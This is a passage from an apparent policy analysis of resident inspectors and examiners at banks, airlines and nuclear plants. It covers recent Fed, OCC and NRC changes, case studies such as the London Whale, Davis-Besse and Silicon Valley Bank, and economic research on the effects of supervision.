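The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether a team did its job. If a bank has no public enforcement actions, its examiners may have found nothing wrong, or they may have written ten MRAs that the bank ignored. Researchers and journalists usually learn which only after a failure, when investigators publish some of the documents.

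Banks also pay for their own supervision. The OCC receives no annual appropriation from Congress and gets most of its money from fees it charges national banks twice a year, based largely on each bank's size. The Fed charges large holding companies for the cost of supervising them and passes the money to the Treasury. An agency with its own income can hire without waiting for Congress and keep working through a government shutdown.

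The OCC depends on fees from the banks it supervises, while the FAA relies on money from Congress. A national bank that dislikes its supervisor can switch to a state charter and take its fees with it. This pressure toward material capture affects the agency more than the individual examiner, whose salary doesn't fall when a bank leaves.

### What the Fed and the OCC changed in 2025 and 2026

Both agencies have narrowed the grounds on which examiners should criticise a bank. The Fed released a first set of principles in November 2025 and replaced it in April 2026. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), Guynn, the Board's director of supervision, and Williams, then his acting deputy, told staff to concentrate on material financial risks and not to be distracted by procedures and documents that pose no such risk. They also warned examiners not to assume that past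 practice should continue.

Suppose that a bank's daily report on its available cash depends on a spreadsheet that one employee maintains. The report has been wrong twice, for a few hours each time, and the bank lost nothing. Examiners could once have written an MRA about the weak process alone. Now, before issuing one, they must conclude in good faith that the fault would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances if left alone, or that it has already done significant harm. If they think the bank could misjudge its cash in a crisis and run short, they can still issue the MRA. Otherwise, they can make a supervisory observation, which the bank is free to ignore.

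The outcome also depends on who found the spreadsheet problem. If the bank found it and promptly began a reasonable repair, the Fed will normally treat it as an observation, even when it is serious enough for an MRA. The FAA's compliance policy similarly rewards firms for coming forward.

Enforcement over an unsafe practice now requires either abnormal harm that has already happened or an "abnormal" probability of such harm, meaning a probability substantially higher than normal or significant. *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls this a substantially higher standard and concludes that the principles on balance favour the supervised institutions.

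The Fed also made MRAs easier to close. Once the bank's internal auditors confirm that it has fixed a problem, examiners should assess the auditors' work and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it. They may repeat the check only if the bank has no adequate audit function or its auditors have not validated the fix. They may not wait to see whether the fix lasts, and if it fails, they issue a new MRA. A Fed examiner who found the bank's new cash report accurate on its first day would have to close the matter, while the FAA inspector in the maintenance example waited a few months and sampled repairs before doing so.

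Horizontal examinations at large banks are now the exception. The Deputy Director of Supervision must first decide that the benefits of each one outweigh its costs. Examiners must then judge each bank against the Fed's expectations, not against the best practice among its peers, and give the banks the results in confidence, with comparisons. This addresses banks' old complaint that the most cautious competitor sets the standard for everyone. With fewer horizontal examinations, a dedicated team will less often learn that its bank is unusual.

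The new principles give Fed examiners fewer reasons to be at the bank, though they do not specify where examiners should sit. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires the Fed to rely as far as possible on the work of a subsidiary bank's main supervisor, which for a national bank is the OCC. On Guynn and Williams's strict reading, Fed staff should examine the subsidiary themselves only if relying on the other agency is not reasonably possible, for example because it withholds information. A belief that the Fed would do the examination differently is not enough. Relying on the OCC spares the bank from answering the same questions twice, but it also makes the Fed less likely to notice if the OCC's team has become too trusting.

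The OCC also reorganised its staff, merging its bank supervision departments in April 2025 and dividing them again from 1 October into groups for large and global institutions, regional and midsize institutions, and community banks (OCC, 2025). According to American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move*, the top group includes banks with at least $500 billion in assets, as well as banks with foreign parents. Community banks have less than $30 billion.

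The reduction in examination work that the OCC announced for January 2026 applies to community banks. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the agency stopped requiring examination activities that no statute or regulation mandates. Federal law still requires on-site examinations of these banks, though examiners may do less on each visit.

In October 2025 the OCC joined the FDIC in proposing to revise how the two agencies communicate criticisms and take enforcement action. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) connects the proposal with the Fed's changes. The OCC has since begun reviewing warnings it had already issued to larger banks. On 27 February 2026 Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, wrote to bank chief executives that the agency was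 reviewing every outstanding MRA that had not led to enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that the OCC is looking for material harm and material risk to a bank's finances or to the deposit insurance fund. Because MRAs are confidential, the public will not see which ones the OCC withdraws.

Gould (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the OCC wants examiners to use judgement in place of "arbitrary checklists". In OCC's *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Activities* (2026), he argues that Washington too often tried to eliminate risk after the 2008 financial crisis, and that this pushed finance into less regulated places where officials have more trouble seeing risks. If he is right, strict supervision of banks makes the financial system harder to supervise. The argument is weaker against MRAs that cost a bank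 little to fix, since few businesses would leave the banking system over them.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, describes the change as "sharpening" the Fed's focus, not narrowing it, according to Reg Report's *New sharpened focus for Fed examiners released* (2025). The Financial Services Forum, the large banks' trade group, welcomed the change in *Forum Welcomes Federal Reserve's Efforts to Improve Bank Supervision* and linked it to similar efforts at the OCC and FDIC.

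Bowman's distinction depends largely on whether weak management counts as a financial risk before it causes losses. The chance that a poor risk committee will overlook a dangerous bet is hard to quantify. Supervisors used to catch such weaknesses partly by criticising the process. A bank can fail within days once depositors panic, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023. The new principles also bar examiners from giving management more weight than the other components of a bank's overall rating.

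However, the Fed's standard covers possible future harm as well as past harm. A loss that would cause a large outflow of cash within a short time clearly qualifies, and the examiner's estimate need only be plausible. The vice chair can also grant exceptions. Much will depend on what managers at the Fed accept as plausible. They may hear more about examiners who are too strict than about those who are too lenient, because Guynn and Williams encourage banks to report any failure by supervisors to follow the principles but do not invite reports of leniency.

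### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, puts more weight on physical presence than any bank supervisor does. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial of resident inspectors in June 1974. Inspectors from regional offices had been spending much of their time at the plants reviewing records, but the agency wanted them to watch work and make their own measurements. The NRC's commissioners adopted the idea in 1977 and sent the first 20 residents to 20 sites the next year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 sped up the programme, and every operating site had a resident by 1981.

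The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the part of its inspection manual in force since July, assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The NRC employed about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Specialists from regional offices and headquarters also carry out 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant, in fields such as radiation protection and fire safety.

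Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed problems it found earlier. Plant workers can bring them safety concerns. A resident or a qualified substitute should be on site every weekday, and coverage should not lapse for more than three working days in a row.

Nights, weekends and holidays get much less attention. The NRC calls these times deep backshift. It requires at least 50 hours of inspection during them each year and wants the visits to be hard to predict. The minimum covers less than 1 percent of the more than 5,600 such hours in a year. This may be enough to keep night crews unsure whether an inspector will come, but it leaves most nights without one.

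Federal regulations require nuclear plants to give resident inspectors an office (the text reproduced by FindLaw suggests 250 square feet) and to let them move around the site much as regular employees do, under the same security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC explained in an early report to Congress that residents inspect without an escort and fetch documents themselves. This gives them an advantage over inspectors who have to ask for documents, because a request reveals to the firm what the inspector is looking for.

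The NRC grades inspectors' findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. For a fault in reactor equipment, analysts estimate how much it added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. Findings above green generally bring extra inspections, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down if the danger is serious enough.

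The Fed now wants bank examiners to estimate probability and severity in much the same way. Nuclear analysts can use a risk model of each plant and long records of equipment failures, while the Fed is still developing its quantitative tests.

Minor findings rank below green. Inspectors pass them to the plant, which has to track and correct them. The NRC forbids inspectors and their managers from tracking them separately, although inspectors may include them in a twice-yearly review of trends. This leaves the firm to notice that small faults are adding up, as an airline's safety management system does.

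### How long residents stay, and how much they inspect

Congress worried from the start that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff. Inspectors live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires each resident to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers should observe every inspector at work at least once a year and must record their view of the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review.

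The NRC also limits the length of a posting. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten because the agency had continued difficulty filling the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The old limit had forced inspectors to move at least every seven years (Hanson 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners also widened the pool of applicants and approved up to three years of full-time telework after a posting ends, so that families need not move at once.

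This change weakens the NRC's safeguard against familiarity when the agency was already struggling to keep residents objective. In its review of its 2025 performance, the NRC (2026) gave itself the lowest rating, red, for maintaining residents' objectivity through diverse experience, and another red for completing its basic inspections. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) also investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' postings and objectivity that year. But an empty post provides no oversight, and a resident in year nine probably knows the plant better than anyone else at the agency.

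On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a larger change. Together with steps the NRC took in 2025 and others it has proposed for security, the change cuts basic inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC kept two residents at each plant but changed what they do. It eliminated five resident inspection procedures, moving their most important parts into others, and kept eight, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Since 2025 inspectors have also generally aimed for the minimum number of samples under each procedure, rather than a higher number as before.

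Resident inspectors at nuclear plants will take over some work from visiting specialists. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' order that staff train residents for this work and hold the 175-hour engineering team inspection every three years instead of annually. The change makes residents' broad knowledge of the plant more useful, but a generalist may miss a design fault that an electrical engineer would have seen. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of the combined effects and left room to restore inspections if safety declines.

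The NRC argues that plants have improved since the current system began in 2000, and that some inspections took many hours and found very little. Congress and the White House had also pressed for efficiency, through the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order. But inspections may find little partly because they encourage plant operators to behave well. Inspectors can also miss serious, detectable faults, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before 2002.

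Critics have objected most openly to a related security decision. In April 2026 the NRC revealed that it would phase out its own mock terrorist attacks, which it had run at every plant every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) ties this to growing interference by the Trump administration. Shorter inspections save the plants money, because the NRC bills each plant for its inspections.

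The three sectors handle practical questions differently. The team-size figures for banks are old, and the posting limit shown for banks applies to the OCC's examiners in charge.

| | Airline (FAA) | Large bank (OCC and Fed) | Nuclear plant (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the staff work | Government offices, with visits to hangars, training centres and cockpits | At the bank or in the agency's offices | An office inside the plant |
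| Team size | Three principal inspectors and the inspectors under them | OCC: 36 on average (2018). Fed: 15 to 20 at each of the eight largest (2014) | Two residents, or three at a site with three reactors, plus visiting specialists |
| Who pays | Congress, through appropriations | Banks, through fees | The plant, through fees |
| Main lever | Withholding approvals the airline needs | Matters requiring attention and ratings, with enforcement behind them | Graded findings that bring more inspection, with shutdown orders behind them |
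| Longest assignment | No fixed limit in federal law | Five years | Ten years, up from seven in 2025 |

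## What assigned inspectors miss

An agency can assign inspectors to a firm and still fail to prevent harm there. Some of the posts may be empty, or the inspectors may see only part of what the firm does. They may see a fault without understanding it, or understand it and warn the firm but fail to follow up. An airline, two banks and a nuclear plant each illustrate one of these failures, and hiring more inspectors would clearly have helped at only one of them.

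### Too few inspectors at United Airlines

The FAA office that oversees United is responsible for no other airline, yet it has not been able to do all the oversight that FAA policy requires. After several engine failures and emergency landings at United, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the office from May 2024 to December 2025, according to Yamat (2026) in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires*. The audit report is dated 18 February 2026. The auditors interviewed inspectors and managers, compared the inspections the office had to make with those it completed, and read a sample of its inspection reports.

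Behm (2026), who was then running the Inspector General's office, told a House subcommittee in March that a third of the inspector posts had been vacant in July 2025 (*Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). High turnover made the shortage worse, because the inspectors who left took their knowledge of the airline with them.

The gaps were clearest at the outside repair shops that do United's most critical maintenance. The FAA office must inspect all 22 of them, but AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* reports that the office missed 8 in fiscal year 2023 and 13 in 2024. The failure at ValuJet in 1996 involved this same kind of outsourced maintenance.

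The office spread its inspectors unevenly across United's fleets. Shepardson reports for Reuters that four people were assigned to about 521 Boeing 737s and three to 53 Boeing 767s, or about 130 aircraft per inspector on one fleet and 18 on the other. The office borrowed staff from other fleets to help with the 737s, which its managers said had the most unplanned events. The FAA's staffing rules allow this, and the auditors recommended that the agency rewrite them to account for fleet size. The FAA also had only two inspectors overseeing United's engine operation, which handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026, according to an *Aviation Week* article reprinted in JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*.

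The office was short of staff, so it dealt with investigations, accidents and incidents first, then surveillance, and then certification if there was time. This order is reasonable, but it means that a shortage cuts into the work most likely to find a problem before it causes an accident.

The office also inspected much of United's maintenance by video. Under FAA policy, inspectors are supposed to postpone an inspection that they cannot do on site for lack of staff or travel money. Inspectors told the auditors that their front-line managers had instructed them to do it virtually instead. *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026), from the aviation blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo, reports that inspectors did about 40 percent of the inspections that should have been on site in 2024 this way. The auditors read 33 of the resulting reports. In nearly half of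 them, inspectors had marked at least 50 percent of the questions "not observable".

That answer is meant for cases such as a de-icing procedure due for inspection in summer. The auditors called its use in virtual inspections improper. The FAA replied that it had prioritized continuity of surveillance when resources were short, and the argument has some merit, because an inspector can check many records as well on a screen as in a hangar. But a postponed inspection leaves a gap that a manager can see, whereas a virtual one is filed as completed even if the inspector could answer only a few of the questions. Behm warned that the models the FAA uses to decide what to inspect next do not allow for the uncertainty that virtual inspections add. The models could therefore treat a repair shop that no inspector has visited for two years like one that inspectors visit every few months.

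Inspectors also had trouble getting United's safety data. They told the auditors that United would not let them read the records of its safety management system remotely. Instead, the airline showed them extracts in video meetings, where they could take notes but not photographs or screenshots. They could also read the records at a United building while an employee supervised, but they could not take copies. According to AirlineGeeks, airlines fear that anything they hand over could become public under the Freedom of Information Act. FAA rules already let an airline mark such data confidential, and inspectors may ask for the records under certain conditions, but some inspectors apparently did not know this.

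So the FAA had a legal right to much of the information and did not use it. An inspector who sees extracts chosen by the airline cannot easily tell whether United's risk assessments are any good, and the method of checking an airline's systems depends on that judgment. Reading sensitive material on the premises without taking copies protects a firm's secrets, but the experience at United suggests that it also makes inspection harder, because an inspector who cannot keep a document cannot compare it with next year's version.

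Some of these complaints were old. Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* reports that the FAA had not fully implemented five recommendations from 2019. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) says the unfinished recommendations were made "since 2019" and links them to reviews of airlines' safety management systems and data. The FAA had dealt with most of the issues from the Inspector General's earlier airline audits, but problems with the use of safety data kept recurring.

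The FAA agreed with five of the six new recommendations and partly with the other, which was to set a policy on when to postpone an inspection. The agency argued that it already had such a policy and that managers needed to make it clearer. It promised to finish its changes by the end of 2026. The other recommendations include a plan to fill vacancies, an independent survey of workloads and office culture, better training on safety data, and help from FAA analysts in tracking questions that inspectors mark "not observable". United told reporters that it had long supported giving the FAA the resources it needs.

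The audit does not show that United was unsafe, or that a missed inspection led to any particular incident. The FAA separately reviewed the airline in 2024 and found no significant safety issues. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but that year the office responsible for United was working partly by video and skipping most of its required visits to critical repair shops.

United held most of the information about its maintenance. The FAA could have identified the gaps in its own oversight from its missed inspections and unanswered questions, but nobody put that information together until the auditors did. Filling the vacancies would have helped most. Until then, the easiest improvement would have been to follow the rule on postponement, so that managers in Washington could see how much work the office was not doing.

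More inspectors would do less to fix a weakness the Inspector General found in the FAA's oversight of American Airlines in 2021, because the inspectors already knew about the maintenance problems but relied on the airline to identify the causes. In 171 of the 185 cases the auditors sampled, FAA inspectors had accepted an explanation from the airline that missed the root cause. The FAA also closed cases before American had put its corrections in place.

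### The part of JPMorgan that examiners did not see

The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, far above its average for a large bank. That year the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades, which its Chief Investment Office made in London.

The Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of this was in fairly safe securities. Examiners regarded the unit as a careful investor and paid closer attention to the bank's main trading business. But the unit also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default on their debts. The face value of these contracts rose from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

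A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses reported in March 2013 that the bank's regular reports to the OCC had combined the portfolio with the unit's other investments, so examiners could have read every page and missed it. The OCC did not receive some of the unit's reports for early 2012, and did not ask for them until April, after newspapers had written about the trades. For a time the bank also stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank, citing a fear of leaks.

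The examiners did have some warning, however. In January 2012 the unit broke its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. The bank told the OCC about the breach and said it was introducing a new model to calculate the figure. The new model cut the unit's reported risk by about half almost immediately. It relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, one of which contained an arithmetic error that understated the risk. The OCC did not question the change. Between January and April the unit broke its risk limits more than 330 times.

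The OCC had an earlier chance in 2010, when its examiners looked at the unit and told the bank to document how it made its investment decisions. The head of the unit, Ina Drew, objected strongly. Senate investigators found that the OCC did not then make sure the bank had complied. When the newspaper stories appeared in April 2012, OCC staff asked the bank for an explanation, accepted its assurances and considered the matter closed. In May the bank disclosed that it had lost $2 billion.

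The traders knew the most, and by the middle of March one of them had worked out that the values they were reporting were about $432 million better than the midpoint of market prices. Their managers knew that the position was losing money and was too large to sell quickly. The bank's risk officers knew about the limit breaches. The OCC had some of the same warnings but not the position data that would have explained them.

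Residence did little good here because the examiners were in the wrong place. According to press reports at the time, they worked in other parts of the bank, and none were at the Chief Investment Office in New York or London. But an examiner sitting next to the traders would only have watched them work and heard the explanations they gave their own managers. A list of the unit's positions, which the OCC could have demanded from any office, would have been more useful. The OCC could have used it to compare the unit's prices with those JPMorgan's own investment bank used for similar contracts. The two sets of prices differed, and the bank itself relied on the comparison when it finally revalued the portfolio.

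The Fed, which supervised the parent company, might also have caught the problem. Its inspector general reported in 2014 that, as early as 2009, a Fed team had recommended a full examination of the Chief Investment Office. The New York Fed planned a narrower one for 2010, did not carry it out, and did not pass its concerns on to the OCC. A reorganisation in 2011 then moved away most of the people who knew about the unit. The Fed's new reliance on the OCC's work would do less harm if the two agencies at least told each other which planned examinations they had dropped.

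### The rust at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had its own NRC resident inspectors. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of its reactor vessel found a cavity beside the nozzle, roughly the size of a football. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, to hold in water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was not designed to hold that pressure.

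NRC analysts later estimated that the added chance of reactor core damage during the previous year was about 6 in 1,000, roughly 60 times the threshold for a red finding.

The water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had been leaking through the cracked nozzle for years. It boiled away and left the acid behind, which corroded the steel wherever the acid stayed wet.

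The signs had been visible since at least 1999. Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters in the radiation monitors so fast that staff changed them every day or two instead of about once a month. Workers repeatedly cleaned boric acid off the units that cooled the air around the reactor. During a shutdown in April 2000, the company's staff photographed reddish deposits that had run down from the vessel's lid and described them in an internal report of the kind that resident inspectors can read.

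The company, FirstEnergy, had all of this, and the resident inspectors knew about several of the symptoms. The NRC's inspector general and an NRC staff task force separately concluded that inspectors had not understood what the symptoms meant.

Each warning sign at Davis-Besse had an innocent explanation. Joints above the lid were known to leak a little at plants of this design, so acid on the lid was a familiar nuisance. Engineers in the industry and at the NRC generally believed that acid on such a hot surface would dry into harmless crystals. The rust could have come from somewhere else. GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC had also inspected the plant less and asked it fewer questions because it regarded the plant as a good performer.

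A resident inspector who sees the same clogged filters every week may also stop finding them strange, though this is hard to prove. A corrosion specialist new to the plant might have asked within an hour where the iron was coming from. Similarly, an outsider with the right data would probably have done better at JPMorgan than the on-site examiners.

Others at the NRC had the knowledge that was missing at the plant. The agency had warned all plants about boric acid corrosion in 1988. In 2001, after inspectors found cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next planned shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

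FirstEnergy had told the NRC that its earlier inspections covered most of the nozzles, without making clear that acid deposits had blocked the view of many. The company later paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case, and juries convicted two of its former engineers of misleading the agency. The people who allowed the delay apparently did not know about the red deposits either. The specialists had a theory of what might be happening and the residents had some of the evidence, but they did not share this information with each other before the decision.

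The company's deception complicates this example. If it had been honest, the NRC's headquarters would have had enough information to order the shutdown in 2001. But honesty would not have helped the residents in 1999 and 2000, when the plant was hiding little from them. They needed training in this kind of corrosion, or a specialist to call, and a habit of asking whether several small oddities had the same cause. The easiest check was to remove the deposits and look at the metal. For about ten years, FirstEnergy had put off cutting the access holes that would have made this simple, and an inspector who understood the danger could have pressed for them.

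The NRC recently decided to give residents part of the visiting engineers' work. The commissioners also ordered extra training, which addresses one of the lessons of Davis-Besse. Whether the training is enough depends on how well a generalist can learn to recognise faults that plants are designed to make rare.

### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its Fed supervisors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, about an hour's drive from the bank's headquarters. They were not resident at the bank, but they had much the same access to its reports and managers as a resident team would. They had found many of its weaknesses, and when it failed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

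The number comes from the Fed's own review, which Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, published seven weeks later. The bank's assets had grown from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It had put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its depositors held far more than the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, so they had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

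In November 2021 supervisors sent the bank six findings about how it managed its cash, two of them urgent, but still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. In May 2022 they issued three more urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit. That August they lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an agreement in which a bank promises to correct specified problems. They had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

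The Fed's supervisors were slower to act on Silicon Valley Bank's interest rate risk, the weakness that did the most damage. The bank had broken its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers lowered the reported risk by changing the model to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer. A new model at JPMorgan had also lowered reported risk ten years earlier. The Fed told Silicon Valley Bank in November 2022 that its modelling was unreliable and planned to lower the rating that covers this risk, but had not done so by the time the bank failed in March 2023.

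On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank.

Barr's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank moved to a different supervisory team in 2021, when it passed $100 billion in assets, and the new team needed time to get to know it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before criticising a bank and to reduce the burden on firms. The Fed had also loosened its rules for banks of this size in 2019, so some stricter requirements took effect late or did not apply.

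Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor and now vice chair for supervision, objected that the review rested on a limited number of unattributed interviews and did not involve the rest of the Board. Barr favoured stricter rules, and the review supports them. But the dates of the findings are on record, and the Fed's inspector general, who examined the failure separately, also concluded that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

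A resident team might have heard sooner that managers were changing the model to make a limit breach go away, and would probably have written a 32nd finding about it. Supervisors in San Francisco already had the reports and the bank already had the warnings, but these carried no consequence. If the Fed had set a deadline for each urgent finding and required the bank to hold more cash or stop paying dividends when it missed one, managers would have had a reason to act in 2022. They might have raised capital then, in a calmer market. But the bank had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, and no supervisor could have undone the losses on them once rates rose.

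The Fed's critics and defenders draw opposite lessons from the 31 findings. Bowman's side can argue that the long list obscured the danger, since many items concerned procedures and only one, issued four months before the bank failed, concerned the modelling of interest rate risk. The Fed's 2026 principles are based on this reasoning. The opposite reading is that the findings about the board and the risk managers were early warnings of exactly the failure that followed, and that examiners would now find it harder to issue them. A shorter list could have brought quicker action on interest rates, but supervisors who already felt they needed more evidence before acting would have had to meet a higher standard.

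## What has been measured about closer supervision

Cases like JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank can't show how often supervision works, because a bank rarely becomes the subject of a Senate investigation when its examiners save it by catching a problem early. Economists have tried to find out by comparing many firms that received different amounts of supervision, mostly in banking, where firms file detailed accounts every quarter.

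### Why a simple comparison misleads

Agencies send more inspectors to the firms that worry them. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) covers 2,008 government inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. After a visit by one inspector, 7.5 percent of platforms had an incident such as a spill, fire or injury within a year. The figure was 8.8 percent after a visit by two inspectors, 14.6 percent after three, and 28.6 percent after four or more, though only 14 visits had a team that large. The increase is more likely because the agency sent bigger teams to the platforms it expected to do badly than because inspectors caused incidents.

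Banks show the same pattern. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2016, revised 2019) that banks whose supervisors spent more hours on them had more bad loans and more volatile earnings. The supervisors had chosen those banks for extra attention, which economists call a selection problem.

A comparison can also make supervision look more effective than it is. Manela (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a commentary on a paper of the same name, points out that a bad economy could both make banks riskier and reduce supervision. A researcher might then attribute the added risk to reduced supervision when the economy caused it.

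Researchers can avoid both problems by finding something that changes the amount of supervision for reasons unrelated to how risky the firms are. They have used old administrative boundaries, the wind, and an office's move to another city.

### What happens to banks when supervisors pay more or less attention

The Fed's 12 districts still have the boundaries set under the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, so a mid-sized bank in one district can be among the largest in another. At the end of 2014, a bank with $20 billion in assets would have ranked second in the Minneapolis district, while the fifth-largest bank in the New York district had more than $500 billion. Hirtle and colleagues expected each Reserve Bank to watch its own biggest banks most closely. As they expected, examiners' time records for 2006 to 2014 showed that the top five or so banks in each district received more than twice the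 hours that their size, complexity, condition and ratings would predict.

The three economists then compared each top-ranked bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, from 1991 to 2014. Bad loans were a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending at the top-ranked banks, and earnings were steadier. The gap in bad loans widened when the industry was in trouble, which is when bank failures do the most harm. Profits were about the same, and growth was not significantly slower.

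Their main estimate is that 20 percent more supervisory hours goes with earnings that are 9 to 10 percent less volatile. A bank fails when its losses use up its capital, and by their calculation the steadier earnings protect a bank from default about as well as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2 percent of its assets. The estimate per hour is less secure than the comparison of banks, since it depends on how many extra hours the top-ranked banks received. An earlier account on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), put the extra hours at only 15 to 50 percent.

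Top-ranked banks may also differ from their matches in ways the data do not capture. The biggest bank in a region might have more loyal depositors or attract better managers. The results held up when the economists matched banks on their share of local deposits and, in a separate test, on recent profits and market value. The economists still could not rule out other differences or see what the examiners did with the extra hours. Top-ranked banks received no more formal warnings than their matches and were no more likely to have a risk committee.

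A more serious limit for the question of resident examiners is that the comparison leaves out the very largest banks, because they had no lower-ranked equivalents. The biggest top-ranked bank included had just under $100 billion in assets, so JPMorgan and the other banks most likely to have a team on the premises are missing.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied a sudden loss of supervision. Until 1989, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home mortgages. In September 1983, the bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, chiefly for better air connections. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and most of those who stayed were clerical staff. Two field supervisors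 were left to cover almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles. Examinations, which a separate staff carried out, fell by 28 percent per institution, and many of those still done lasted only part of a day.

Normal oversight did not return for about two years. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the roughly 170 federally chartered institutions in the district with those elsewhere under the same rules. Congress had recently allowed all of them to make riskier property loans. After supervision collapsed, the institutions in the district put about 3.5 percentage points more of their assets into these loans than the others did, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The average institution's capital was only about 3.5 percent of its assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have made many insolvent.

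The institutions also grew 15 to 21 percent more than their counterparts. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, suggesting they were getting safer, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital ratios fell by about one percentage point relative to their counterparts.

Two comparisons count against the region's oil economy as the explanation. Commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors, did not take on more of these loans. Institutions in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which lay in another supervisory district, although neither state produced much oil. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the federal insurance fund, but they describe the calculation as naive. Insolvent institutions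 also stayed open longer, which made their failures more expensive. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions.

The resignations provide the strongest evidence that supervision restrains firms, because they had nothing to do with the condition of the institutions. But they removed almost all supervision from a weak industry that had just gained new powers, so they are a poor guide to the effect of adding one examiner at a bank that already has 36.

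Research on the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 suggests that supervisors also have to act on what they find. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors accurately foresaw most bank failures. Where supervisors were stricter, for reasons unrelated to the banks, banks recognised more of their losses and paid smaller dividends, and failing banks closed sooner. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had also found many of its weaknesses but were slow to act on them.

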